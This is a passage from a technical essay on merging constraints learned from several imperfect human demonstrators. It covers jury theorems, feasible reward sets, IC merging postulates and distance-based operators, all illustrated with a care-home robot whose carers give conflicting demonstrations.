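The theorem also requires independence, and preventing people from copying each other is not enough to ensure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that make people right or wrong together even when they vote in secret, such as shared evidence, a shared way of thinking, or noise and heat in the room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated".

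Suppose, for example, that the lamp by the bed works on five evenings in six. When it works, each carer judges the position of the tube correctly 80% of the time. When it fails, the tube looks clear of the robot's path and each carer is right only 20% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, as before, but a majority of three is now right 76.4% of the time. Adding more carers can never raise this above about 83%, because the majority will nearly always be wrong when the lamp is out. This agrees with Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, proved under weaker assumptions, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

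The lamp also illustrates a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as fundamental, which is that independence and competence are each plausible, but rarely under the same description of the situation. Independence is plausible only if we hold the shared circumstances fixed, for instance by looking only at evenings when the lamp is out, but on those evenings the carers are not competent. One way out is to require only that people are competent more often than not, so that a reliability of 80% is at least as common as one of 20%. Larger groups are then more reliable, though still not infallible.

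A few carers who trained in different places may therefore be more useful to a designer than many from the same shift. Using different inference methods would also help, since a single program applied to everyone can introduce the same error into each carer's inferred constraints.

### When nobody knows who is reliable

The majority calculation and most of belief merging treat the sources as equally reliable, though designers usually have no evidence that they are. Liberatore argues in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* that equal weights are a fair default for preferences, where each member of a group is entitled to the same say, but a mistake for beliefs. He supports this with an example in which two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are, with 0 being the most likely.

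| Scenario | First source | Second source | Total, equal weights | Total, first source counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, B wins outright because it has the lowest total. If we learn that the first source is twice as reliable, B and C tie. So someone who knows nothing about reliability and assumes it is equal reaches a firmer conclusion than someone who knows more, when it should be the reverse.

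Liberatore's remedy is to try every possible set of positive weights and keep each scenario that wins under at least one of them. Only what is true in all the remaining scenarios counts as established. The number of sources behind a claim no longer matters, because a single source might be more reliable than all the others together. He points out that many widely repeated beliefs are false, such as the belief that Napoleon was short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief merging discusses a case in which three of four medical experts think a vaccine works and one thinks it doesn't. It describes accepting the majority's claim as intuitive, as long as all four experts count equally. This is compatible with Liberatore's position because the two start from different information about how reliable the sources are.

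In the care home, let a plan's penalty be the total weight of the people who object to it. Plan 001's penalty is Ben's weight, while 100 and 110 each have a penalty of Ana's and Chloe's weights combined. Ben's plans therefore win or tie if he is at least as reliable as the other two combined, and otherwise 001 does. If the weights are unknown, all three plans remain. Plans 000 and 011 are ruled out whatever the weights, because 001 satisfies everyone each of them satisfies, plus one more person. The remaining plans are those allowed after either of the two minimal removals, which are dropping Ben's constraints or dropping Ana's and Chloe's, so Ben is not blamed merely for being in the minority. In logic, the sets of constraints left after these removals are called maximal consistent subsets, which a later section uses for merging.

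The designer can do better without knowing exact weights. If there is good reason to think that nobody is twice as reliable as anybody else, Ben cannot outweigh both colleagues, and only 001 remains. Liberatore proves more generally that, with any upper limit on the weights, a view that enough sources share will prevail.

He also considers the case in which one source is entirely right but nobody knows which. For example, a cardiologist, a lung specialist and an allergist disagree about a patient, and whoever's field covers the actual illness is probably right about everything. The method treats each source in turn as correct and uses the others only to choose among the possibilities that source allows. Every result is then acceptable to at least one source, which rules out compromises that nobody proposed. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this again gives 001, 100 and 110.

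Keeping three possibilities open is cautious when they are beliefs, but risky when they are plans and the robot may carry out any of them. With the points used earlier, the robot would again pick 110, which only Ben accepts. Liberatore's method therefore permits too much if the merged set is used as a list of permitted actions. It suits a robot that asks for help, or waits, when the remaining plans differ on something important.

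### An allowance for each demonstrator

The methods so far correct for mistakes after the program has inferred each person's set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for them during the inference. (This is a different Kim from the one behind the maze experiment.) The method assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to do the same thing and that none of them does it perfectly. It learns a reward instead of a constraint, and it intersects sets of possible rewards instead of sets of plans.

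It describes each demonstrator's policy by its *occupancy measure*, *d*, which records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action. Later visits count for less, and the entries add up to 1. A reward *r* gives each pair a value, with no negative values and a total of 1 so that different rewards are on the same scale. The policy's return is *r* · *d*, the value of each pair times how often the policy visits it, summed over all pairs. Its shortfall under *r* is

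SubOpt(*r*, *d*) = (highest return that any policy can achieve under *r*) − *r* · *d*

The designer declares an allowance εₖ for each demonstrator *k*, an upper limit on that person's shortfall under the true reward. The *feasible reward set* then contains every reward that keeps all the demonstrators within their allowances:

SubOpt(*r*, *dₖ*) ≤ εₖ for every *k*

An allowance of zero treats the demonstrator as perfect, while a large one hardly restricts the reward. Because these conditions are linear in the unknowns, standard linear programming can search the set directly.

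#### What each new person adds

A new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it does remove some if

ε′ < α / |*Z*|

where ε′ is the new person's allowance, *Z* is the collection of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new person's visits that fall outside it. The proof uses a single reward, which divides its value equally among the pairs in *Z* and gives nothing elsewhere. It explains all the earlier demonstrators perfectly, since everything they did was equally good and nothing else was worth doing. The new person spends a share α of their visits where this reward pays nothing, so their shortfall under it is α/|*Z*|. If that exceeds their allowance, the reward has to go.

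With 40 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends half their visits elsewhere, this condition requires an allowance below 0.0125. That is small, but in proportion to the rewards, which are spread thinly over many pairs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact requirement is that at least one reward still in the set gives the newcomer a shortfall larger than ε′.

The reward in the proof is based on the mistaken assumption from the previous section that anything nobody did must be bad. A new demonstrator who does something different helps to correct it.

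#### Recovering the true goal from imperfect people

A small set of rewards is useful only if those rewards favour the right behaviour. Kim and colleagues measure this by the gap, which is the largest shortfall that the truly best policy, with occupancy measure *d*\*, has under any reward in the set. They prove two limits on the gap.

For any blend of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, the gap is at most the distance from that blend to *d*\* (the absolute differences, summed over all pairs) plus their allowances blended in the same proportions. This limit is useful when the demonstrators' combined behavior is close to the best policy. For example, if a blend is 0.04 from *d*\* and its allowance is 0.01, no reward in the set makes the best policy look more than 0.05 worse than another.

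The other limit needs demonstrators whose shortfalls rule out every wrong reward, though none of them has to be near-perfect. For each reward under which the best policy falls short by more than δ, some demonstrator must meet two conditions. Under some correct reward, that person's shortfall must be within δ of the allowance. Changing from that correct reward to the wrong one must also raise the best policy's return by more than it raises that person's. The person's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds the allowance, which excludes that reward. If every such reward can be excluded this way, the gap is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators is enough to achieve this for any positive δ.

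Each allowance therefore has to cover the person's true shortfall without exceeding it by much. If the designer declares 0.3 for somebody whose true shortfall is 0.1, the extra 0.2 permits rewards that this person's behaviour could have ruled out.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. They compared it with maximum-entropy inference, which fits a single reward that makes everyone's behaviour as probable as possible. Each demonstrator supplied 100 paths with an allowance of 0.1. The table shows the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

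| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal than the last | Feasible reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result is more impressive in the single-portal case, where no demonstrator knows more than a twentieth of the shortcuts. The learned reward still comes close to favouring a route that uses all of them. Maximum entropy hardly improves, because it rewards what people do most often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal.

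A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the same structure. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools and gave a dummy answer when a problem needed a different one. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. The rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

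This approach handles an outnumbered expert much better than counting does. If a hundred incompetent demonstrators are given allowances as large as their incompetence warrants, they exclude almost nothing, so they cannot outvote one good demonstrator with a small allowance. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy can fail badly on such data. However, the approach requires someone to know which demonstrators are incompetent and by how much.

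#### What happens when people really disagree

The guarantees depend on the allowances not excluding any of the true rewards the method is meant to recover, an assumption Kim and colleagues call dataset consistency. If the designer underestimates somebody's shortfall, the allowance excludes a correct reward. If two people want different things, there may be no informative reward that keeps both within small allowances.

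The feasible set never becomes empty, even when people contradict each other, unlike the intersection of acceptable sets for Ana, Ben and Chloe. A constant reward, which values every action in every state equally, makes all policies equally good. Nobody has any shortfall under it, so it fits every demonstrator, whatever they did and however small their allowances. A contradiction between people therefore produces a set of rewards that carry almost no information, and a program that only checks whether a solution exists will never detect the contradiction.

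If each evening in the care home is a single choice among the eight plans, with rewards that add up to 1 and allowances of zero, then every demonstrated plan must tie for the highest reward. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage in average return over a poor baseline policy. Suppose the baseline picks plans at random. If everybody shows 001, that plan can receive the entire reward and the advantage is 0.875. If Ana and Chloe show 001 and Ben shows 100, the two plans must share the reward and the advantage falls to 0.375. If eight people each show a different plan, only the constant reward remains and the advantage is zero. Tracking the advantage gives a designer a warning that the feasible set alone does not.

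Comparisons between demonstrators can also reveal a conflict. If the designer knows that one person outperforms another by at least some margin, the reward must also reflect that difference, which a constant reward can't do. The set of rewards that meet every condition can then be empty. For example, no reward can make Ana better than Ben, Ben better than Chloe and Chloe better than Ana.

When the allowances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs. That is reasonable for a skill, where performance has an agreed measure, but much less so for a limit. If the designer keeps Ana's and Chloe's allowances at zero and raises Ben's to 1, the maximum, the selection rule puts the entire reward on 001 and the advantage rises from 0.375 to 0.54. The result improves by that measure only because the designer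 has treated Ben's wish to bring the robot into the room as incompetence. That is the right correction if Ben was confused about the task, but if he meant it, the designer has settled the dispute against him by setting a parameter.

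## What a merging rule should guarantee

Correcting errors and separating contexts removes some of the conflicts between demonstrators. For the rest, the designer needs a merging operator. Researchers compare the many available operators by *postulates*, which are conditions on how the merged set must depend on the profile and the integrity constraint. In *Logic Based Merging*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011) describe the nine standard postulates as the basic properties to expect of a merging operator. They call an operator that satisfies all nine an IC merging operator, where IC stands for integrity constraint.

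The postulates are stated for logical formulas, but they also apply to the sets of plans that the formulas describe. Let *K* be the set of plans one demonstrator accepts, *E* a profile, and μ the set of plans that meet the integrity constraint. Δ(*E*, μ) is the merged set. ⋂*E* contains the plans that everyone in *E* accepts, and ⋃*E* contains those that at least one person in *E* accepts. *E*₁ ⊔ *E*₂ combines the profiles of two groups, keeping duplicates, and ≡ means "the same apart from wording and order".

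| Postulate | In symbols | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| IC0 | Δ(*E*, μ) ⊆ μ | Every merged plan meets the integrity constraint, whatever the demonstrators accept. |
| IC1 | If μ ≠ ∅, then Δ(*E*, μ) ≠ ∅ | If any plan meets the integrity constraint, the merged set contains at least one plan, however badly the demonstrators conflict. |
| IC2 | If ⋂*E* ∩ μ ≠ ∅, then Δ(*E*, μ) = ⋂*E* ∩ μ | If the integrity constraint allows any plans that all the demonstrators accept, the merged set contains exactly those plans. |
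| IC3 | If *E*₁ ≡ *E*₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then Δ(*E*₁, μ₁) = Δ(*E*₂, μ₂) | Rewording the constraints or listing the demonstrators in another order changes nothing. |
| IC4 | If *K*₁ ⊆ μ and *K*₂ ⊆ μ, then Δ({*K*₁, *K*₂}, μ) ∩ *K*₁ ≠ ∅ exactly when Δ({*K*₁, *K*₂}, μ) ∩ *K*₂ ≠ ∅ | If the integrity constraint allows everything that two demonstrators accept, the merged set has a plan for one of them only if it has a plan for the other. |
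| IC5 | Δ(*E*₁, μ) ∩ Δ(*E*₂, μ) ⊆ Δ(*E*₁ ⊔ *E*₂, μ) | A plan in the merged sets of two separate groups of demonstrators is also in the merged set of the combined group. |
| IC6 | If Δ(*E*₁, μ) ∩ Δ(*E*₂, μ) ≠ ∅, then Δ(*E*₁ ⊔ *E*₂, μ) ⊆ Δ(*E*₁, μ) ∩ Δ(*E*₂, μ) | If the two groups' merged sets have any plan in common, the combined group's merged set contains only such plans. |
| IC7 | Δ(*E*, μ₁) ∩ μ₂ ⊆ Δ(*E*, μ₁ ∩ μ₂) | When the integrity constraint becomes stricter, the demonstrators' merged plans stay in the merged set if it still allows them. |
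| IC8 | If Δ(*E*, μ₁) ∩ μ₂ ≠ ∅, then Δ(*E*, μ₁ ∩ μ₂) ⊆ Δ(*E*, μ₁) ∩ μ₂ | If at least one of the demonstrators' merged plans survives the stricter integrity constraint, no new plan enters the merged set. |

The last four are easier to follow in pairs. Suppose the day shift's merged set is 000 and 001, and the night shift's is 001 and 011. IC5 and IC6 together make 001 the only result for the whole staff. If the home then bans filming, IC7 keeps 001 in the merged set, and IC8 keeps out any plan that wasn't already there, such as 100.

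### Four further postulates

The nine postulates leave open whose wishes should prevail in a conflict. The *majority postulate* (Maj) requires that for some number *n*,

Δ(*E*₁ ⊔ *E*₂ⁿ, μ) ⊆ Δ(*E*₂, μ)

where *E*₂ⁿ is *n* copies of *E*₂. In other words, if enough demonstrators share one group's constraints, that group gets its way. The postulate does not fix how many are enough.

The *arbitration postulate* (Arb) favours results that satisfy each person as far as possible. Write μ₁ ⊖ μ₂ for the plans that belong to only one of μ₁ and μ₂. If neither of those sets contains the other, and

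Δ({*K*₁}, μ₁) = Δ({*K*₂}, μ₂) and Δ({*K*₁, *K*₂}, μ₁ ⊖ μ₂) = μ₁ ⊖ μ₂,

then Δ({*K*₁, *K*₂}, μ₁ ∪ μ₂) = Δ({*K*₁}, μ₁).

μ₁ and μ₂ can be thought of as menus of plans. Suppose one carer accepts only 000, another accepts only 011, and the operator treats plans as closer when they differ on fewer features. The operator would choose 001 for the first carer if μ₁ contained 001 and 011, and would also choose 001 for the second carer if μ₂ contained 001 and 000. If the operator treats 000 and 011 as equally good for both carers together, arbitration requires it to choose the middle option, 001, from the combined menu.

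Konieczny and Pino Pérez show the difference between the two postulates with four co-owners of a block of flats, who can build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more raises the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent. The third opposes any building and any increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park at the current rent. Under the majority operator, the owners build everything and the rent rises, so the third owner loses on every point. Under the arbitration operator, they build either the tennis court or the car park and the rent stays the same. This result is gentler, but none of the four owners had found it acceptable.

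The *disjunction postulate* (Disj), from Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Disjunctive Merging*, excludes results of that kind:

If ⋃*E* ∩ μ ≠ ∅, then Δ(*E*, μ) ⊆ ⋃*E*.

If the integrity constraint allows at least one plan that somebody accepts, every plan the merged constraints allow must be acceptable to at least one person.

Schwind and Marquis add a *consensus condition* (CO):

For every *K* in *E*, if *K* ∩ μ ≠ ∅, then *K* ∩ Δ(*E*, μ) ≠ ∅.

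The consensus condition requires that everyone who accepts some allowed plan find at least one acceptable plan in the merged set. It implies IC4 and extends its protection to groups of any size, but no operator can satisfy it together with IC2 and IC6. Suppose the integrity constraint allows only 001 and 100, Ana accepts only 001, and Ben accepts only 100. The consensus condition puts both plans in their merged set. Now suppose a third person joins who, like Ben, accepts only 100. By IC2, merging the third person's constraints alone gives 100. That overlaps with Ana and Ben's merged set, so by IC6 the result for all three people is 100 alone, which Ana doesn't accept. Schwind and Marquis also prove that the condition is incompatible with IC2 and the majority postulate. A designer who wants every demonstrator to have an acceptable plan in the merged set must therefore give up IC2 or IC6. Schwind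 and Marquis give up IC6, which they say some researchers already consider too strong.

### The ranking behind every IC operator

Konieczny and Pino Pérez's *representation theorem* describes every operator that satisfies the nine postulates. For each profile, such an operator ranks all the plans from best to worst, with ties allowed, and returns the best ones that meet the integrity constraint:

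Δ(*E*, μ) = min(μ, ≤ᴱ)

Here ≤ᴱ is the ranking for profile *E*, and "min" picks out the plans in μ that no other plan in μ beats. The theorem also works in the other direction. Any way of assigning rankings to profiles produces an operator that satisfies all nine postulates, provided it meets six conditions:

1. Plans that everyone accepts tie with each other.
2. A plan that everyone accepts ranks above any plan that somebody rejects.
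3. Equivalent profiles have the same ranking.
4. With two demonstrators, for every plan that one accepts, the other accepts a plan that ranks at least as high.
5. If two groups both rank one plan at least as high as another, so does the combined group.
6. If one of those groups ranks it strictly higher, so does the combined group.

The first two conditions correspond to IC2 and the others to IC3, IC4, IC5 and IC6 in turn. The remaining postulates hold for any rule that takes the best allowed plans from a fixed ranking. Three of the optional postulates also have counterparts. For the majority postulate, if a group ranks one plan above another, adding enough copies of that group to any other group must make the combined group rank the two plans the same way. For arbitration, if one person ranks plan *x* above *y*, another ranks *x* above *z*, and the pair together rank *y* and *z* equal, then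 the pair must rank *x* above both. For disjunction, any plan that somebody accepts must rank above any plan that nobody accepts.

We can recover the ranking from the operator by setting the integrity constraint to allow only two plans at a time. If the operator returns only one of them, that plan ranks higher, and if it returns both, they tie. IC1 guarantees a result for every pair. IC7 and IC8 ensure that these results fit into a single ranking and agree with the operator's choices from larger sets.

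One ranking that meets all six conditions orders plans by how many people accept them (a later section examines this rule). For Ana, Ben and Chloe, 001 comes first with two people. Plans 000, 011, 100 and 110 tie for second with one each, and 010, 101 and 111 tie for last with none. With no integrity constraint the robot gets 001, and if it has to enter the room it gets 100 and 110. The designer can therefore use one ranking for every room and regulation. But a ranking only compares plans and does not set a threshold for acceptable ones, and the theorem does not determine which of the many possible rankings the designer should adopt.

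### How well the postulates suit constraints

Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider the postulates sensible for goals as well as beliefs, and wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet proposed postulates to tell the two apart. *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, gives a statistical argument for beliefs that treats people as imperfect witnesses to a single truth. The best guess is then the possibility that makes their combined testimony most probable. If their errors are independent and follow the same pattern for everyone, a rule that always makes the best guess must satisfy all nine postulates except IC2 and IC4, which it may violate. But the argument needs a truth for the witnesses to report, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez remark that the idea of a "true goal" makes little sense. The argument therefore supports merging the carers' views about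 the oxygen tube much better than merging their views about the camera.

IC1 is harmless for beliefs, because the world is always in some state, so at least one possibility must be correct, but there may be no acceptable plan. Suppose the resident cannot get out of bed, so the robot has to go in, and regulations require it to report a refused dose. Only 101 and 111 remain, and Ana, Ben and Chloe reject both. An operator that satisfies IC1 must still return at least one of them, even though the robot would probably do better to stop and call a nurse. The disjunction postulate and the consensus condition don't prevent this, because neither applies when the integrity constraint leaves no plan that anybody accepts. The designer could add calling a nurse to the list of plans, but if no one has demonstrated it, there may at first be no record of anyone accepting it either.

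#### Exact overlap

IC2 fully determines the merged set whenever the demonstrators' sets overlap. For Ana and Chloe, every operator that satisfies it must return only 001. That would be reasonable if the designer knew both sets for certain. But if the program was wrong to infer that Chloe insists on a report, 000 would also suit them both, and IC2 does not let the operator keep a plan that only nearly fits the learned sets. If the program was wrong about Ana and she actually rejects 001, the robot's only plan breaks her limits.

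Larger groups make this worse. In the earlier example of 50 people who accept all eight plans, inference errors alone emptied the overlap 53% of the time. In the other 47%, IC2 requires the rule to return the overlap, which is a single plan in about three-quarters of those cases. The other seven plans are just as acceptable, but chance errors have ruled them out.

A wrongly inferred ban can also make an operator that follows IC2 more permissive. Suppose the program wrongly drops 001 from Ana's set, which leaves her with 000, while Chloe still has 001 and 011. The two sets no longer overlap, so IC2 no longer applies. Ranking plans by the number of people who accept them now gives a three-way tie between 000, 001 and 011. With the points used earlier, where filming is worth 1 and reporting nothing, the robot picks 011 and films the room, even though Ana objects to filming.

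#### Equal standing for two people

IC4 ignores how much is at stake for each person and how reliable the evidence about them is. If the resident shows that the robot should stay out and a visiting technician shows it coming in, the merged set cannot include a plan that suits the resident without including one that suits the technician. IC3 also rules out giving the resident more weight, because it doesn't let the operator depend on who holds which set.

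Equal treatment can also be wrong when the question has a correct answer and both sources are equally competent. Suppose carers sometimes overlook an oxygen tube blocking the robot's path, but never think a clear path is blocked. If one carer reports that the path is clear and another that it is blocked, it must be blocked. But IC1 requires the operator to leave at least one of the two answers possible, and IC4 then requires it to leave the other possible too, so it cannot conclude that the path is blocked.

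IC4 has had critics within belief merging too. *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (2018) observes that some very natural operators fail it. More generally, *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) reports that Meyer rejected two of the merging principles in 2000 because many plausible operations do not obey them. A designer with a good reason to favour one demonstrator could reasonably drop IC4, but should record that reason before anyone sees the result it produces.

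Someone who cares about fairness may find IC4 too weak because it covers only profiles of two people. The nine postulates therefore allow an operator to return 001 for Ana, Ben and Chloe and leave Ben with nothing. *Beyond IC Postulates* (Haret, Pfandler and Woltran) adapts several wider fairness conditions from voting theory, such as a ban on operators that always follow the same person.

IC4 also applies only if the integrity constraint allows everything each person accepts. When the resident cannot get up, the integrity constraint excludes both of Ana's plans, so IC4 no longer protects her when the robot is about to enter. Her recordings still suggest that she would want the camera off once the robot is inside. In *Belief base rationalization for propositional merging*, Schwind, Konieczny and Marquis argue that when the integrity constraint is a physical law, merging should include correcting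 each base to respect it. For Ana, that would mean working out which plans she would accept given that the robot has to come in, preferably by asking her.

Even where IC4 applies, it guarantees equality only in the merged set. Suppose an operator merges only Ana's and Ben's constraints and returns 000, which Ana accepts, and 100, which Ben accepts. IC4 and the consensus condition both hold. But the robot carries out one plan per evening, and entering is worth 2 points, so it follows Ben's plan every time. To give Ana and Ben equal influence over what the robot does, the designer also has to control how it chooses from the merged set, for example by making it alternate.

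### Plans that everyone rejects

The nine postulates do not ensure that a merging rule respects a prohibition all the demonstrators share. *Disjunctive Merging*, by Everaere and colleagues, shows that only some of the operators satisfying all nine also satisfy the disjunction postulate. For example, if one carer accepts only 000 and another only 011, an IC operator may return 001 and 010, which are halfway between the two but acceptable to neither carer.

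Whether a merging rule should be allowed to choose an outcome that nobody proposed depends on the kind of disagreement. Everaere and colleagues give two examples. In the first, several physicians each recommend a prescription for the same patient. Mixing the prescriptions could do harm, so the group should choose one that somebody proposed. In the second, John and Mary want to spend an evening together. He would like sushi and then a film, and she would like risotto and then the theatre. Sushi followed by the theatre is a sensible compromise, but the disjunction postulate would forbid it because neither of them suggested it.

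The care-home case could fall into either category. In plan 101 the robot enters, keeps the camera off and reports a refused dose. All three people reject this plan, Ana and Chloe because the robot enters and Ben because it reports. Yet each gets something from it, since Ben gets the visit, Chloe gets the report and Ana isn't filmed. All three sets of constraints imply the limit "never enter and report on the same evening", though the three people may never have thought of it. If entering and reporting have nothing to do with each other, plan 101 resembles the sushi and the theatre. If Ben avoids reports because they bring a nurse into a room where the robot is already in the way, the plan is closer to a mixed prescription.

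A program given only the acceptable sets cannot distinguish these cases, so the disjunction postulate seems the better default for constraints. Its drawback is that the robot sometimes loses a harmless compromise, or a plan that is in nobody's acceptable set only because nobody had a reason to try it. Without the postulate, the robot may try a combination that no demonstrator has endorsed, and the designer may discover the problem only afterwards. If the people are available to answer questions, the designer can ask all three about 101.

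A simple way to impose disjunction on any operator is to add "somebody accepts this plan" to the integrity constraint. Everaere and colleagues warn that the modified operator may no longer satisfy IC1, IC5 or IC6, even if the original did. For a robot, losing IC1 may be an advantage. When everybody rejects every allowed plan, as with the resident who cannot get up and the compulsory report, the modified operator returns nothing, and the robot can use this empty result as a signal to stop.

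### Cautious beliefs and permissive constraints

A larger merged set is cautious when it contains the possibilities a group leaves open, but risky when it contains the plans an agent is allowed to carry out. A merged belief that leaves many possibilities open commits the group to very little, so when belief-merging researchers call a result weak, they usually mean that it is safe but uninformative. A weak constraint protects people least, because it lets the agent do almost anything.

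Some operators that seem reasonable in the theory are alarming when we read them this way. Schwind and Marquis discuss the *drastic* merging operator, which returns the plans that everyone accepts if there are any, and otherwise everything the integrity constraint allows. It satisfies the consensus condition and every postulate except IC6. When the sources' beliefs conflict, using this operator amounts to acknowledging the conflict and concluding nothing. But when it is applied to Ana, Ben and Chloe's constraints, it permits all eight plans, including the three that nobody accepts.

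The *basic* merging operator is less extreme. In a conflict it returns every allowed plan that at least one person accepts, and it satisfies the same postulates plus disjunction. Here it returns the same five plans as pooling the recordings, and the robot again picks 110, which only Ben accepts. A designer who only counted postulates would rate this operator very highly.

The consensus condition causes a similar problem. Schwind and Marquis prove that any operator that satisfies it along with IC0 and IC8 must return large sets when people disagree. For this profile, the operator must include all five of those plans. They object that the group learns hardly anything new from such a merged belief, and they drop IC8 as well as IC6 to get stronger results. The objection is more serious for a robot, because a condition meant to protect each demonstrator ends up permitting almost everything that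 any of them has ruled out. The condition makes sense when people will each use the merged belief to refine their own, which is the situation Schwind and Marquis had in mind. But an agent has to pick one plan and act on it, so people have no chance to refine the result first.

#### "Any will do" and "unknown which will do"

A set of several plans can also mean two different things. Chloe's set contains 001 and 011. The usual reading is that she doesn't mind whether the camera is on. But the program may have included both plans because it could not tell which one she wants. The set is the same in both cases, and IC2 treats them alike.

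Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate this ambiguity with the example of a couple buying a car. Mary wants a small, cheap car that is not German. Peter's set contains two options: a small, expensive German car and a large, cheap one that is not German. Most merging operators return the two cheap non-German cars, small or large, as if Peter had never mentioned the expensive one. That is fine if he would be equally happy with either option. But he may want one in particular, and nobody knows which. If it is the expensive German car, a fair compromise with Mary would be a small car that is either German or expensive, but not both.

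For such cases, Konieczny and Pino Pérez propose *confluence operators*, which merge every combination of single options separately and collect all the results. In the car example, this adds the two compromises to the two cheap cars. These operators satisfy only half of IC2, because they keep the plans that everyone accepts but may add others. Konieczny and Pino Pérez suggest reading the result as all the agreements that a negotiation might reach.

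Confluence operators handle uncertainty sensibly for a negotiation, but the result would be dangerous as a list of permissions, because uncertainty about what people want would give the robot more freedom when it should make the robot more careful. Suppose the program cannot determine which of her two plans Ana wants, or which of her two Chloe wants. A confluence operator like the one in the car example returns all four plans that keep the robot outside, whereas IC2 would have allowed only 001. One of the four is 010, in which the robot films and reports nothing, and neither woman accepts it.

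If any plan in the merged set will do, the robot can choose whichever performs the task best. If only one will do and nobody knows which, the robot needs a plan that is acceptable under every interpretation, and there may not be one. In Chloe's case, 001 is wrong if she insists on video and 011 is wrong if she insists on having none. The designer should store, with each acceptable set, whether its plans are interchangeable or only possibly acceptable. Asking Chloe one question about the camera would show which applies to her.

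## Merging by distance

The representation theorem shows that every IC merging operator ranks the plans, but it doesn't provide a way to find a suitable ranking. The usual method is to rank plans by distance, with plans closer to what the demonstrators accept ranked higher.

### From distances to a merged set

Konieczny and Pino Pérez construct these operators in three steps. First, the designer chooses a distance *d* between plans. The most familiar is the *Hamming distance*, the number of yes/no features on which two plans differ, so 000 and 011 are 2 apart.

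Next, the distance from a plan *x* to one person's acceptable set *K* is the distance to the nearest plan in that set:

*d*(*x*, *K*) = min over *y* in *K* of *d*(*x*, *y*)

With the Hamming distance, a plan's distance from a person's set of accepted plans is the smallest number of features that would have to change for the person to accept it. Ben accepts plans 100 and 110. Plan 001 differs from 100 on two features and from 110 on all three, so it is 2 away from Ben's set. Any plan he accepts has distance 0.

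Finally, a function *f* combines everyone's distances into a score for the whole profile:

*d*(*x*, *E*) = *f*(*d*(*x*, *K*₁), …, *d*(*x*, *K*ₙ))

The merged set Δ(*E*, μ) contains the plans with the lowest score among those the integrity constraint allows.

The *sum* rule adds the distances. The *maximum* rule takes the largest one, so a plan's score depends only on whoever is furthest from accepting it. The *leximax* rule, or GMax, breaks ties in the maximum rule. It sorts each plan's distances from largest to smallest and compares the lists at the first entry where they differ.

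Here are the scores for Ana, Ben and Chloe, with the best in each column in bold.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Maximum | GMax list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** | **1** | **(1, 1, 0)** |
| 001 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** | (1, 1, 1) |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** | (1, 1, 1) |
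| 110 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | (2, 2, 0) |
| 111 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | (2, 1, 1) |

With no integrity constraint, the sum rule returns {000, 001}, the maximum rule {000, 010, 101} and GMax {000}. Ana and Chloe both accept plan 001, but it is two features away from any plan Ben accepts. Plan 000 is one feature away for Ben and one for Chloe. The sum rule ranks these two plans equally, while GMax ranks 000 higher because nobody is more than one feature away from accepting it.

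The rules also differ in how they respond to the number of people who share a view. If two more carers shared Ben's acceptable set, the sum rule would return only 100, and the robot would enter the room. The maximum rule would return the same three plans, because repeating a distance cannot raise the largest one. GMax would return 000 no matter how many carers shared Ben's set.

### Which postulates each rule satisfies

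| Rule | Nine IC postulates | Majority | Arbitration | Disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | all | yes | no | no |
| Maximum | all except IC6 | no | yes | no |
| GMax | all | no | yes | no |

The entries are for the Hamming distance, but most of them also hold for many other distances. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that the sum and GMax rules satisfy all nine postulates for any distance that is the same in both directions and zero only between identical plans.

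The maximum rule fails IC6 in the care home. Merging only Ben's and Chloe's constraints gives {000, 010, 101, 111}, and Ana's alone give {000, 001}. Only 000 is in both results, so IC6 requires the rule to return 000 alone for all three people. The maximum rule also returns 010 and 101, even though both are worse than 000 for Ana and no closer to what Ben or Chloe accepts. This happens because once one person is one feature away, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone else is too.

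To test the disjunction postulate, suppose the resident cannot get up and the robot has to enter. The maximum rule and GMax return only 101, and the sum rule returns 100 and 101. Ben accepts 100, but nobody accepts 101.

### When a compromise breaks everyone's limits

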